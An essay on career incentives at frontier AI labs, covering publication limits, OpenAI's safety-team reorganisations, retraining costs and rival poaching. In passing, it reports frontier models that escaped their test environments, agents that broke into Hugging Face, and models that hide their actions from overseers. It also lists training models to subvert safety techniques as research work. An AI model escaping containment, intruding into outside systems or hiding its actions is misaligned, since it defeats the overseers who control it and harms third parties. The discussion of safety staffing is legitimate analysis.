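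If AI researchers have similar preferences, a lab that stops them from publishing is in effect cutting their pay. A lab could also attract people to safety work by giving safety researchers more freedom to publish than their colleagues.

It is hard to say how much money being allowed to publish is worth to researchers at a frontier lab. Young biologists may need papers to get their next job, while a well-known AI researcher may not. Jobs that allow publishing may also differ in other ways, such as shorter hours. And some scientists don't care much about publishing.

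### What labs let researchers publish

Google DeepMind's restrictions are the best documented. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the lab had made it harder to publish research, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) adds that "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and that researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the lab now releasing the transformer papers, which described the design behind today's language models.

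DeepMind blocked some papers, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. The lab replied that its publication rules spare researchers wasted effort by telling them early what they can publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year, according to a summary on the personal blog joshuaberkowitz.us. All of these accounts draw on the same Financial Times article, so they don't confirm one another. The rules may have changed since 2025. The policies at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are less well documented.

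Labs publish a good deal of safety research, probably because it gives away fewer commercial secrets than capabilities research and improves the company's reputation. OpenAI's 2026 account of its new training safeguards even included how much computing the monitoring used. Zeff reported for WIRED that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it disclosed that the model showed worrying misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models.

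But safety research often finds faults in the lab's own products, and DeepMind has reportedly withheld such findings. Sherwood News wrote that the lab held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on preparing for highly capable AI, cited limits on publishing as one of his reasons for leaving in 2024.

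Official safety documents can also be late or thin. Fortune (2025) reported that Google published a six-page summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after first releasing the model as a public preview. British lawmakers complained that the summary lacked real detail about outside testing and called the delay a breach of trust. Google DeepMind defended its conduct.

There is little reason to think that moving to safety work reliably brings more freedom to publish. How freely researchers can publish probably depends on the result. A general method for monitoring models may be easier to publish than a new training method, but evidence that the company's best-selling model deceives its users may be harder to publish than either.

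### OpenAI's safety teams since 2024

When a lab reorganises its safety teams, capabilities researchers may take it as a sign of how much management values safety work. OpenAI has made several such changes.

OpenAI set up a superalignment team in 2023 to study long-term dangers from AI, and disbanded it in 2024. The company had not given the team the compute it promised, according to Fortune (2024). Jan Leike, who led the team, resigned and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted in The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*. The missing compute is better evidence of the team's low standing than the decision to disband it, because the team still had its name and leader when management failed to provide the compute.

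OpenAI's closure of its mission alignment team in early 2026 is much weaker evidence. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". The company had created the team in 2024 to promote its mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. Ropek's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (2026) described it as the company's alignment research unit, apparently confusing it with another team. A spokesperson told Ropek that the change was a routine reorganisation and the staff were doing similar work elsewhere.

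In July 2026, OpenAI merged safety into research under Mia Glaese, already vice president of research and head of alignment. This change affected many more people. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. In a memo that Zeff saw, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which made safety work harder to coordinate. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader once before in the previous two years.

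The merger could raise the standing of safety work. If safety researchers help shape a model from the start, they can share the credit for it, whereas a separate team that arrives shortly before launch may be known mainly for causing delays. Glaese's background in alignment should help too, since it means the leader understands what good safety research looks like. Someone who moves from capabilities to safety would also stay in the same part of the company, where the same people might decide on promotions.

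In *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, the critical newsletter aidatumpoint emphasised that Glaese reports to Chen, the executive responsible for building new models. The multitask model gives some support to critics of the merger. If one manager must deliver both new models and safety, and superiors can easily measure only progress on new models, safety may get less of that manager's attention. But two teams can share a manager and still have separate goals, so the merger doesn't necessarily combine the two jobs.

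In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, saying the team still existed, with research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to the head of safety, Saachi Jain (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for particular risks.

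OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the change as "deeper integration" of research, safety, security and model development, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. The head of preparedness the company had hired earlier in the year was still there in July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026). Giving each risk to a named leader may make responsibility clearer. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, it is better to make one person responsible for each task. But Constantin's concern was that no single team has the whole picture.

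This doesn't show whether safety work gained or lost standing at OpenAI overall. Outsiders can see titles and reporting lines, but usually not which teams get compute, who wins promotions or how often a safety researcher's objection delays a launch. Staff can see more, and some were unhappy. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the teams aligning the most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation, just as it emerged that those models had escaped their test environments. A capabilities researcher considering a move might see a team in that state as a poor place to build a career, even if management valued its work.

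### How a crisis changes standing

A crisis can quickly change what colleagues admire. If a lab's newest model has broken out of its test environment, the people who can explain how become the most important in the lab. Formal rewards change more slowly. The table gives rough guesses for an acknowledged crisis.

| Source of standing | Who controls it | Likely change |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' opinion | Researchers at the lab and elsewhere | Favours safety within days |
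| Compute | Senior management | Can move to safety within weeks, if other projects give some up |
| Credit for a release | Project leaders | People who leave before the launch may lose it |
| Promotion | Managers and review panels | Old rules probably apply at the next review |
| Papers | Managers and lawyers | Limits may tighten |

Suppose Ines moves to safety in March and her next promotion review is in September. The panel uses criteria written before the crisis, which require a large contribution to a released model. By then she has spent six months building a monitor that isn't finished, while a colleague who stayed on the coding project has contributed to a release. Everyone on the panel may think Ines did the more important work and still promote the colleague, because that is what the criteria require.

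Shorter release cycles, such as those Chen described, reduce this problem somewhat. If a lab launches a model every two months instead of every year, Ines can finish her current release, collect the credit and then move. In a fast-moving crisis, though, two months may be too long to wait.

Publication could easily become harder, because a detailed paper on how a model escaped might help attackers, and the company's lawyers may worry about lawsuits or a fall in the share price. The researchers who investigate could do the most important work of their careers and be unable to tell anyone outside the lab. Labs might agree to share findings if the same danger affected them all, but sharing a report privately with rivals does less for a researcher's reputation than publishing it.

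Researchers have even less career incentive to move to safety work if a crisis stays unacknowledged. The move still looks like an overreaction, and management has no public reason to change the promotion rules. Safety staff may also lose standing if people blame them for failing to prevent the problem or for making a fuss about it.

Standing gained by moving to safety work in a crisis may also fade. Researchers have seen labs promise resources to safety teams and then shift to products, as at OpenAI in 2024, when many safety staff left. Someone who expects interest in safety to last six months may prefer to keep a reputation in capabilities work that will still be useful in two years. A frightening model can add to that reputation, since the people who built it have shown they can make something extremely powerful.

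### Promotion tracks and named credit

A lab could reduce these risks by giving safety and capabilities researchers equal promotion tracks, with the same levels, pay bands and chances of reaching the top. Equal titles would achieve little if promotion panels still looked for benchmark gains, so the panels would need senior safety researchers who can judge a well-designed experiment with a disappointing result. The lab could also promise that anyone who moves to safety work during a crisis will keep their level, and that their first review will be based on the quality of their work instead of its measured results.

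Numerical targets for safety work could recreate the problem in the multitask model, even though they would look fairer. If a panel counts the number of jailbreaks fixed, researchers will fix many easy ones and neglect a difficult flaw that matters more. Weaker rewards for benchmark gains would avoid this. They would also slow progress on capabilities, which a lab may be willing to accept in a crisis.

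Named credit is easier to give. A lab can list the safety researchers who worked on a model beside the people who trained it, and keep the names of those who left the project early to work on safety. If Ines had done most of the coding work before she moved, her name would still appear at launch. Being listed among a thousand names would mean little, so a short description of each person's contribution would help.

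Researchers usually have to persuade the lab to let them publish. The lab could instead release safety research after, say, 90 days unless a manager gave written reasons for holding it back. Work too dangerous to publish could go to a few trusted outside experts, who could later vouch for the researcher without revealing the details. Stern's evidence suggests that some researchers would accept lower pay in return for such a publication rule, though a lab would find it hardest to keep when the results were embarrassing.

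Promises of compute need similar protection. OpenAI failed to give its superalignment team the compute it had promised, so researchers have good reason to doubt an announcement that safety will get a large share. A lab could set the allocation in advance and show staff each month how much the safety teams had received. Ines could then check whether her new team had enough compute for serious work before she gave up her place on the old one.

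## Interest in capabilities problems and the cost of changing field

Even if the lab guaranteed Ines her shares, level and compute, she might still not want to move to safety work. She may enjoy designing coding tasks and expect monitoring to bore her. She may have spent six years getting good at her job and dread being a beginner again. Or she may believe that a better coding model is the most useful thing she could help build.

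In the decision rule, these reasons affect how much a researcher enjoys her work, what she would give up to retrain and how much good she expects to do. A manager could try to tell them apart by asking what would change her mind. If she stays because she enjoys the work, an absorbing safety problem might be enough to move her. If she is worried about her skills, she may want six months to learn without deadlines. If neither offer tempts her, she probably believes that capabilities work does good. Many researchers will have all of these reasons but mention only the most flattering one.

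### What industrial scientists want from a job

Scientists in industry tend to say that interesting problems matter to them more than money. *What Makes Them Tick?* (Sauermann and Cohen, 2010) used a US government survey of people with doctorates to study 1,707 scientists and engineers who did research and development at for-profit companies. In 2001 the respondents rated how important seven job features were to them, from 1 (not important at all) to 4 (very important).

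| Feature of the job | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Intellectual challenge | 3.75 |
| Independence | 3.56 |
| Salary | 3.49 |
| Opportunities for advancement | 3.42 |
| Job security | 3.40 |
| Responsibility | 3.35 |
| Contribution to society | 3.25 |

Two years later the same people reported how many US patent applications had named them as an inventor in the previous five years. Sauermann and Cohen compared people with similar experience, training and employers. Those who rated challenge and independence one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation, here 0.45 points) had about 19% more applications. Those who rated salary one standard deviation higher had about 16% more. Caring more about society made no clear difference. Longer hours explained almost none of these gaps, so people who wanted a challenge seem to have worked differently, perhaps by choosing harder projects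 or thinking about them more intensely.

The ratings for challenge and salary were almost uncorrelated (0.01), so a lab can't assume that a researcher who loves the problems won't mind a pay cut. People who wanted hard problems were somewhat more likely to want to contribute to society too (a correlation of 0.32). That is mildly encouraging for moving researchers to safety work, provided the safety problems are hard enough to interest them.

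The high rating for independence also matters, because Ines may resent building a monitor if a manager orders her to, even though she would have enjoyed the project had she chosen it herself.

These ratings are weak evidence of what people would do when they had to choose. Many respondents called both challenge and salary "very important", and the survey didn't measure how much pay they would give up for a better problem. People may also exaggerate motives that sound admirable. Researchers choosing between a problem and several million dollars may be quite unlike these respondents, whose average salary was about $92,000. Interests do seem to last, though, since 77% of respondents gave challenge the same rating in 2003 as in 2001. This suggests that a lab will have more success changing the work it offers than changing what its researchers like.

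### The belief that capabilities work does good

A researcher who thinks capabilities work is valuable can make a good case for staying. A model that speeds up research in general could help with many diseases at once, and millions of biologists already use AlphaFold2. If better models would bring a treatment forward by a year, then delaying those models by a year would also harm the patients who need it sooner, even though nobody can identify them.

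Safety research also needs capable models to study. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company had trained to work on tasks for long periods. When staff began using it internally, they saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations. Researchers would have struggled to find those problems in a weaker model that gave up sooner.

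The last argument is that if a careful lab slows down, a less careful one will take the lead. Physicists made a similar argument in the dispute over the hydrogen bomb. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Luis Alvarez testified in 1954 that his overpowering reason for building the bomb was fear of waking up one day to headlines about a Soviet explosion off Siberia.

All of these arguments suit people who already like capabilities work and are paid well to do it. The arguments may still be right, but this is a reason for researchers to check them extra carefully.

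Suppose better models would lead to treatments that save 1 million lives a year. Delaying them by six months would lead to 500,000 more deaths. Suppose also that a disaster involving AI could kill 1 billion people, and six months of extra safety work would reduce its probability by 0.05 percentage points. The safety work would also save 500,000 lives on average, so the two choices are equally good. A researcher who expects a larger reduction should favour the delay. But nobody can measure a change that small, so a researcher who wants to stay in capabilities work can easily choose an estimate that justifies it.

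The need for frontier models is a good reason for somebody to train them, but a weaker reason for Ines to keep improving them, because OpenAI's long-running model already existed when staff discovered its failures. The company then needed people to study and fix those failures. The argument is more convincing if the next model will be dangerous in ways that no current model is, and if researchers can study it safely before anyone releases it.

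The argument about rivals assumes that they will go just as fast whatever a careful lab does. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the wartime laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, questioned a similar assumption at his 1954 security hearing. In 1949 he had advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. He testified that he had expected American restraint to make a Soviet attempt less likely, and less likely to succeed, while an American success would have given the Soviet Union more reason to try (Polenberg, 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an edited transcript of the hearing). He never thought restraint would guarantee anything, and by 1954 he no longer had an opinion on whether the Soviet Union would have held back.

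Rival AI labs may respond to each other's releases, because a stronger model shows competitors that such a model is possible and perhaps how much money it can make. But a lab that is only a few months ahead may gain so little from releasing first that one competitor's restraint would hardly slow the others.

### Los Alamos after the German threat had faded

Many scientists joined the atomic bomb project at Los Alamos, New Mexico, because they feared that Nazi Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany had abandoned its effort. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the laboratory's British team, decided that he no longer had a reason to be there and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

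*Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985) describes why colleagues who shared Rotblat's original motive stayed on the project. The most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. These scientists planned to join the debate about using the bomb only after the first test. Others accepted the argument that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should stop but worried that taking a stand alone would harm their careers.

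Rotblat thought that scientists with a social conscience were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work.

The laboratory did not slow down after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Oppenheimer testified that he could remember no period of harder work than the one between the surrender and the use of the bomb in August, and that people were frantic to finish it before the war ended. The original reason for haste had gone, but the war with Japan provided another, and by then the researchers were very close to finding out whether the bomb worked.

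Rotblat's account has weaknesses as evidence about motives. He published it forty years later, and he was the one who left, so he may have been too harsh on those who stayed. He also couldn't discuss the question with colleagues after announcing his departure, so he relied on earlier and later conversations. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* calls him the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons. That may be true, but the laboratory's intelligence chief insisted that Rotblat keep his reasons secret, and the official explanation was that Rotblat was worried about his wife in Poland. Anyone else who left for moral reasons could have given a similar excuse.

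The comparison with AI labs is also imperfect. Rotblat's colleagues were at war, and saving soldiers' lives was a serious reason to continue. No one offered them a different job using their knowledge to make the bomb less dangerous. A frontier lab can make that kind of offer, so an AI researcher with doubts doesn't have to choose between carrying on and leaving. Rotblat had to find other work for himself, and he moved into medical uses of nuclear physics. He spent the rest of his academic career at a medical college, which shows that a determined specialist can change field without wasting his training.

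### What Oppenheimer meant by "technically sweet"

People often quote another of Oppenheimer's remarks as a confession that scientists will build anything interesting. He told the hearing that scientists who come across something "technically sweet" simply do it, and leave the argument over how to use it until they have succeeded. He said this was how it had been with the atomic bomb.

Oppenheimer was mainly explaining why he had changed his mind about the hydrogen bomb. He called the design available in 1949 "a tortured thing", and its poor prospects made it easier to argue against building the weapon at all. By 1951 physicists had found a much better design. Oppenheimer thought his committee would have written a different report in 1949 if it had known about the later design. Polenberg's transcript shows that he still saw a military, political and humane problem in what to do with the bomb,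 but no longer questioned whether to make it.

Curiosity is only part of the explanation. The technical advance also strengthened the strategic case for building the bomb, since an enemy might discover a workable design too. And Oppenheimer had a motive to stress how completely the new design had won him over, because he was defending himself against the charge that he had obstructed the programme. Still, his account describes a danger that AI labs could face. If a new training method works much better than anyone expected, researchers may become keenest to continue just when the result ought to worry them.

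A lab could ask its researchers, in calm times, to write down what evidence would persuade them to stop or change their work. Somebody who wrote "a model that hides its actions from us" in January would find it harder to invent a new justification for continuing in June. They might still do so, and a private note would put very little pressure on them.

### How much it costs to change a scientist's direction

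Researchers who want to change their work still have to learn something new. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much funding it takes to change the direction of biomedical research. The US National Institutes of Health lets scientists propose their own projects, but also sets money aside for topics it chooses. Myers measured how closely each chosen topic resembled a scientist's earlier publications, then looked at who applied and how much money was available. The model also accounted for scientists not applying because they expected too much competition.

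Scientists strongly preferred topics close to their existing work. Getting them to pursue a project one standard deviation less similar required a fourfold increase in expected funding, which is the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it. An earlier version of the study put the cost at an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018).

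The shift in topic was surprisingly small. Myers gives the example of scientists who have just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A very similar next project would test a dengue vaccine in monkeys, while a more typical one would test a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. If the scientists had a 20% chance of a $500,000 grant for the dengue project, they would need about a 20% chance of $2 million to find the DNA vaccine project equally attractive.

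The $1 million is research funding, most of which would go on staff and equipment, so a lab can't use it to work out how large a bonus Ines would want. Some of the cost Myers measured would also hardly arise at a lab. Single pieces of biomedical equipment often cost over $100,000, whereas Ines would use the same computer cluster in her new job. She would still have to learn new ideas and might still prefer the old ones, but the study doesn't separate these factors from the price of equipment.

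Myers also found that the targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may have more than made up for the extra cost of paying scientists to change topic. If strong researchers are willing to take on a neglected safety problem, a lab may get good value from transferring them, even at a high cost.

### The pivot penalty

A willing researcher may still do worse work in a new area. In *The pivot penalty in research* (Nature, 2025), Hill, Yin, Stein and colleagues measured this across millions of scientific papers and patents. For each paper, they compared the journals it cited with the journals the author had cited before. A score of 0 meant the same mix, and a score of 1 meant no overlap. They then checked whether the paper was among the 5% most cited in its field and year.

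About 7% of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work reached the top 5%, compared with roughly 2% of those furthest from it. The gap has grown over the past five decades, and it appeared in nearly every field and at every career stage.

Researchers who change field may differ from those who don't. Some may move because their old research was going badly, in which case poor results led to the move rather than the other way round. To reduce this concern, Hill and colleagues looked at events that pushed or pulled researchers into new areas, such as the retraction of other people's papers they had built on, and the COVID-19 pandemic, which drew in scientists from distant fields. COVID papers were highly cited overall, but those by researchers who had moved a long way still did worse than those by researchers who had started nearby.

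Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, because a newcomer's good paper may get little attention from people who have never heard of its author. But other evidence also suggests that newcomers make real mistakes. Route Fifty (2020) reported that the rush into COVID research produced fast tests, vast amounts of shared data and record progress on vaccines, but also sloppy clinical trials and misleading papers by overconfident people working outside their expertise.

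The pivot penalty probably overstates the loss from most moves inside a frontier lab. Two people who train language models have far more in common than a virologist and a physicist who both study COVID. Redeployed researchers can also join a team that already knows the subject, and their old colleagues still work in the same building.

Moving a researcher to safety work can be worthwhile even if she is much less productive there. If Ines does safety work 60% as well as she designs coding tasks, but the safety work is twice as valuable, moving her produces 20% more value. If moving lowers a researcher's chance of an important result from 7% to 2%, a safety result would have to be three and a half times as valuable as a capabilities result to give the same expected value. A serious crisis might well raise the value of safety work that much, but it might also leave too little time for a newcomer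 to learn the field.

### Skills that transfer and skills that don't

The closest matches are tasks that use a researcher's familiar tools to look for a different kind of failure. Someone who writes coding tasks and scoring programs for RL could help turn the failures of OpenAI's long-running model into new evaluations. A specialist in data selection could work on projects such as LASER, a method described on OpenAI's alignment research blog. To find the data most worth using in safety evaluations, LASER combines reasoning models with simple programs that sort examples into categories.

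Engineers who make models run faster could help a safety team by making monitoring more efficient. Monitoring of the kind OpenAI introduced in 2026 takes a lot of computing, so a monitor that needed less could cover far more of a lab's work. The table lists what researchers could reuse in four such tasks and what they would probably have to learn.

| Safety task | Skills that carry over | What a newcomer has to learn |
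|---|---|---|
| Building evaluations from failures in long-running models | Designing tasks and writing scoring programs | How to spot harmful behaviour that still leads to a correct answer |
| Choosing data for safety evaluations | Sorting and sampling large datasets | Which rare conversations reveal a serious problem |
| Making monitoring cheaper | Running models on fewer chips | How many warning signs a cheaper monitor will miss |
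| Training models to subvert safety techniques | Running RL experiments | How to think like an attacker and design a fair test |

Some expertise is much less useful outside capabilities work. A researcher may have spent years learning which mixture of coding tasks will raise a model's score, but that knowledge won't help her decide whether a monitor that has raised no alarms is working. She may also have to unlearn the habit of moving on after a good result, because on a safety team a good result may mean the test is flawed.

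Because safety results are harder to measure, a newcomer's mistakes can also go unnoticed for longer. If Ines builds a poor monitor, her managers may take more risks for months because they trust it.

Suppose a capabilities researcher starts a safety job at 40% of an experienced colleague's productivity and improves steadily until she matches that colleague after six months. In the first three months she does about 1.7 months' worth of work. Over two years she does about 22 months' worth, so she loses little in the long run. The work lost to retraining therefore matters most in a short crisis.

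Teaching newcomers also takes experienced researchers' time. If 100 researchers joined a safety team of 20, and each needed a day a week of an experienced colleague's help, each experienced member would have five newcomers to teach and no time left for research. If a lab moved everyone at once, the amount of competent safety research it did could fall at first.

### What urgency does to interest and belief

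A crisis can make safety problems much more interesting. The question of why a model hid its actions is more absorbing if the model did it yesterday on the company's own computers. The answer also affects a decision managers must make this week, and the investigator may be the first person to see something nobody predicted.

The early months of COVID are loosely consistent with this. Kellogg Insight's *How Has Covid-19 Shaped Scientists—and the Future of Science?* reported a survey in which scientists' average working week fell from 61.4 hours to 54.4, while those in COVID-related fields reported working more. Interest in the research may explain the difference, but COVID researchers may also have had more to do, and laboratories in other fields had closed.

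Capabilities work can become more exciting at the same time. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached a record in mid-August, a few weeks after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. AI agents now do much of the routine troubleshooting, while people still choose the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. For someone who loves having ideas and hates fixing broken code, this may be the best the job has ever been. (Some of the experiments may have been safety research, which would benefit from the same help.)

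In a crisis, researchers also find it harder to believe comfortably that capabilities work does good. Ines could dismiss a warning from an outside critic more easily than one from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in an essay on OpenAI's alignment blog. She would find evidence from her own model even harder to dismiss.

But Ines could draw the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. If the newest model is dangerous, she may think it more important that a responsible lab reaches the next one first. Many scientists at Los Alamos found a new reason to build the bomb after losing their original one. A crisis is most likely to change Ines's mind when it undermines the argument she relies on. Seeing how much harm a model could do may lead someone who stays for AI's medical benefits to reconsider, but someone who stays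 because of rivals will first want to know what those rivals are doing.

A capabilities researcher's skills change more slowly than her interests or beliefs. Even if she decided that safety was more interesting and important than her current work, she would still be a beginner at it.

### Matching people to nearby safety problems

Carefully matching researchers to new problems reduces the retraining they need and may preserve much of their enjoyment. In the NIH data, a match in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times as large an effect on a scientist's choice as one at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). If lab researchers are at all like these scientists, a general appeal for volunteers will work much less well than offering Ines a specific problem that needs exactly what she knows.

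A lab could borrow the way Myers measured similarity, which comes from a method for finding related medical papers:

Similarity of two documents = sum over all topics of (weight of the topic in the first × weight of the topic in the second)

Weight of a topic in a document = how strongly it features there × √(1 / how common the topic is everywhere)

The second formula gives rare topics more weight. Suppose Ines's past projects and a proposed safety project both mention Python, which appears in 10,000 of the lab's documents, and models that cheat on coding tests, which appear in 100. If each topic has a strength of 1 in both, Python adds 1/10,000 to the similarity score, while cheating on tests adds 1/100, or 100 times as much. Nearly everyone at the lab knows Python, so it does little to help decide who should do the project.

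The score is only a guide to whom to ask. It would not reflect skills that Ines has never written about, or whether she would enjoy the project. She should be able to choose from several projects, since the scientists in Sauermann and Cohen's survey valued independence almost as highly as challenge.

Newcomers also need somebody to teach them. Physics Today identified a mentor in the new field and money to explore it as two keys to a successful change of direction, and reported that scientists who had made the change found it both scary and exhilarating. A lab could lend capabilities researchers to safety teams for six weeks in ordinary times, so that they would know some of the people and tools before a crisis and the safety staff wouldn't have to train everybody at once.

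Matching researchers to safety projects that resemble their capabilities work has two drawbacks. Those projects are the most likely to make models more capable, and a lab could fill them with willing people while nobody works on harder problems, such as judging what a monitor has missed when it raises no alerts. The lab could give the similar projects to people it needs to be useful within weeks, and ask a smaller number who want a bigger change to start learning the less familiar problems before they become urgent.

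## Offers from rival firms

Even a researcher offered a well-chosen safety project may leave if another company will pay her to continue her old work. When only Lab A acknowledged a crisis, Ines preferred safety work to staying on a frozen project, but she preferred a rival's offer to both.

Poaching means hiring a rival's current employees by making them direct offers. Frontier labs do it because few people have the experience the labs need, and most of those people already work for a competitor.

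### How labs hire from one another

Hardly anyone learns to train a frontier model outside a frontier lab, because few other employers have enough computing power. Zeki, a British data company, tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten AI companies (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). Probably only a small fraction of them have led a large training run. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), the most sought-after researchers bring judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience running enormous experiments, and the ability to attract other good scientists. A rival can't get these from a paper or a copy of the code.

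Rival firms approach researchers directly. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly kept a "literal list" of the researchers he wanted (Fortune, 2025). Offers during Meta's hiring spree included large cash bonuses and compensation for the shares people would lose by leaving, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. That compensation removes much of the incentive to stay that unvested shares create. A researcher with $9 million of unvested shares is no worse off for resigning if her new employer replaces them. Her current lab may then make a counter-offer with higher pay.

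Companies also hire researchers in groups. Google paid more than $2 billion in a deal that brought it Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, and part of his team at the startup Character.AI. In June 2026 Shazeer left for OpenAI. Sometimes a group follows one person without a deal between companies. When John Jumper moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic the same month, two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon joined him.

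Well-known researchers could leave even if no rival lab was hiring, because they can start their own companies. David Silver, who helped create the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left DeepMind after nearly 13 years to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, and three colleagues left to launch Discovery Loop.

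### Meta's 2025 campaign

In June 2025 Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs and began recruiting for it from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others. Sam Altman said Meta was making "giant offers" of $100 million to many OpenAI staff, and that none of his best people had accepted.

At least eight OpenAI researchers left for Meta in about a week. Fortune's *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water* (2025) reports that Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, who had set up OpenAI's Zurich office, announced that they were joining Meta, but that Beyer called the $100 million figure "fake news". Trapit Bansal left for Meta at about the same time. Gurman and Wagner (2025) then reported that Meta had hired Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren.

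Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, accused Altman of being dishonest about the offers and said Altman was making counter-offers to keep people, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’*. But Bosworth didn't deny that some packages were huge. Siegler pointed out that Bosworth objected mainly to the suggestion that everyone was getting such an offer, and to calling the money a sign-on bonus.

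The largest reported sums come from unnamed sources. Wired reported that Meta offered packages of up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year and some shares vesting immediately. At least ten such offers went to OpenAI employees, according to the summary in The Decoder (2025), and most were for leadership roles. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* noted that a Meta spokesperson called reports of $300 million packages false.

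Wired also reported that Meta made offers of $200 million to more than $1 billion to staff at Thinking Machines, none of whom accepted at the time. Meta disputed this too, saying it had approached only a handful of people there. TechRepublic's *Meta's Reported Billion-Dollar AI Poaching Attempt Failed* (2025) suggested that the staff refused because they believed in the startup's mission, though they may also have expected their shares to become very valuable.

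Meta's financial reports give firmer evidence of the total cost. In its 2025 results, Meta told investors that employee pay would be the second-largest cause of growth in its 2026 expenses, after infrastructure, because of its investment in technical staff. This confirms that the campaign was expensive but does not show how much any one researcher received.

### The market in late 2026

Meta's rivals soon poached people back from Meta and from one another. Zeki's data suggest that Anthropic has done best and that DeepMind has lost much of its earlier advantage.

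| Lab | Period | Researchers and engineers hired for each one who left |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 5.7 |
| Meta | 2025 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | Second quarter of 2023 | About 12 |
| Google DeepMind | Third quarter of 2026 | About 2 |

These ratios overstate how well fast-growing companies retain staff, because a lab that hires many people will have a high ratio even if an ordinary number leave. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year and OpenAI's by about 97%. Combined with the 2025 ratios, those growth rates imply that for every 100 such staff at the start of a year, Anthropic lost about 7 and OpenAI about 21. These estimates are rough because the growth rates and the ratios may cover different periods, but the gap between the labs is still large.

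Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. At least 60% therefore took their skills directly to a major competitor. Five current and former employees told Nolan that people were leaving because of cash-heavy offers, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, poor morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they listed. They didn't mention safety. (Anthropic has since listed, so new recruits there have missed that chance.)

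DeepMind's experience also suggests that researchers may leave if a lab changes their work while rivals are hiring. The Financial Times reported in July that DeepMind had moved most of the AlphaFold2 paper's authors to other projects over the previous year, including some related to its Gemini models. Thirteen of the 29 authors have left the company. A former engineer told Nolan that people who had joined a research lab "suddenly" had to build products for Google. However, some of the thirteen may have left before the reassignments, and moving scientists to product work is very different from asking them to make a dangerous model safe.

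### Why an offer matters even if the researcher refuses it

An offer from a rival firm raises the amount a lab must pay to move a researcher to safety work. Without such an offer, Ines would have moved for no extra pay. In the crisis that only Lab A acknowledged, the rival's offer was worth $250,000 more to her than moving to safety, so Lab A would have to add more than that to make her choose safety work. For 200 researchers in her position, the total would exceed $50 million.

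The lab may also have to raise pay for people who have no outside offer, because managers don't know everyone who has received one and a raise for one researcher annoys colleagues who do the same job. OpenAI increased pay after losing staff to Meta, and the increase benefited people who had never heard from a Meta recruiter. Nusca linked OpenAI's decision to drop its vesting cliff to the same competition for staff.

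Counter-offers can make safety work less attractive. Rivals bid most for people who can improve the next model, so those people get the raises. This widens the pay gap between capabilities and safety work, unless researchers can keep their raises when they change teams.

Researchers also have reason to protect the offers they might get later. Knowledge of how to train the newest models probably goes out of date within a year or two. If Ines spends that time on safety, rivals may be less keen to hire her for her old job. Even if she never intends to leave, she may stay on capabilities work to keep the option open.

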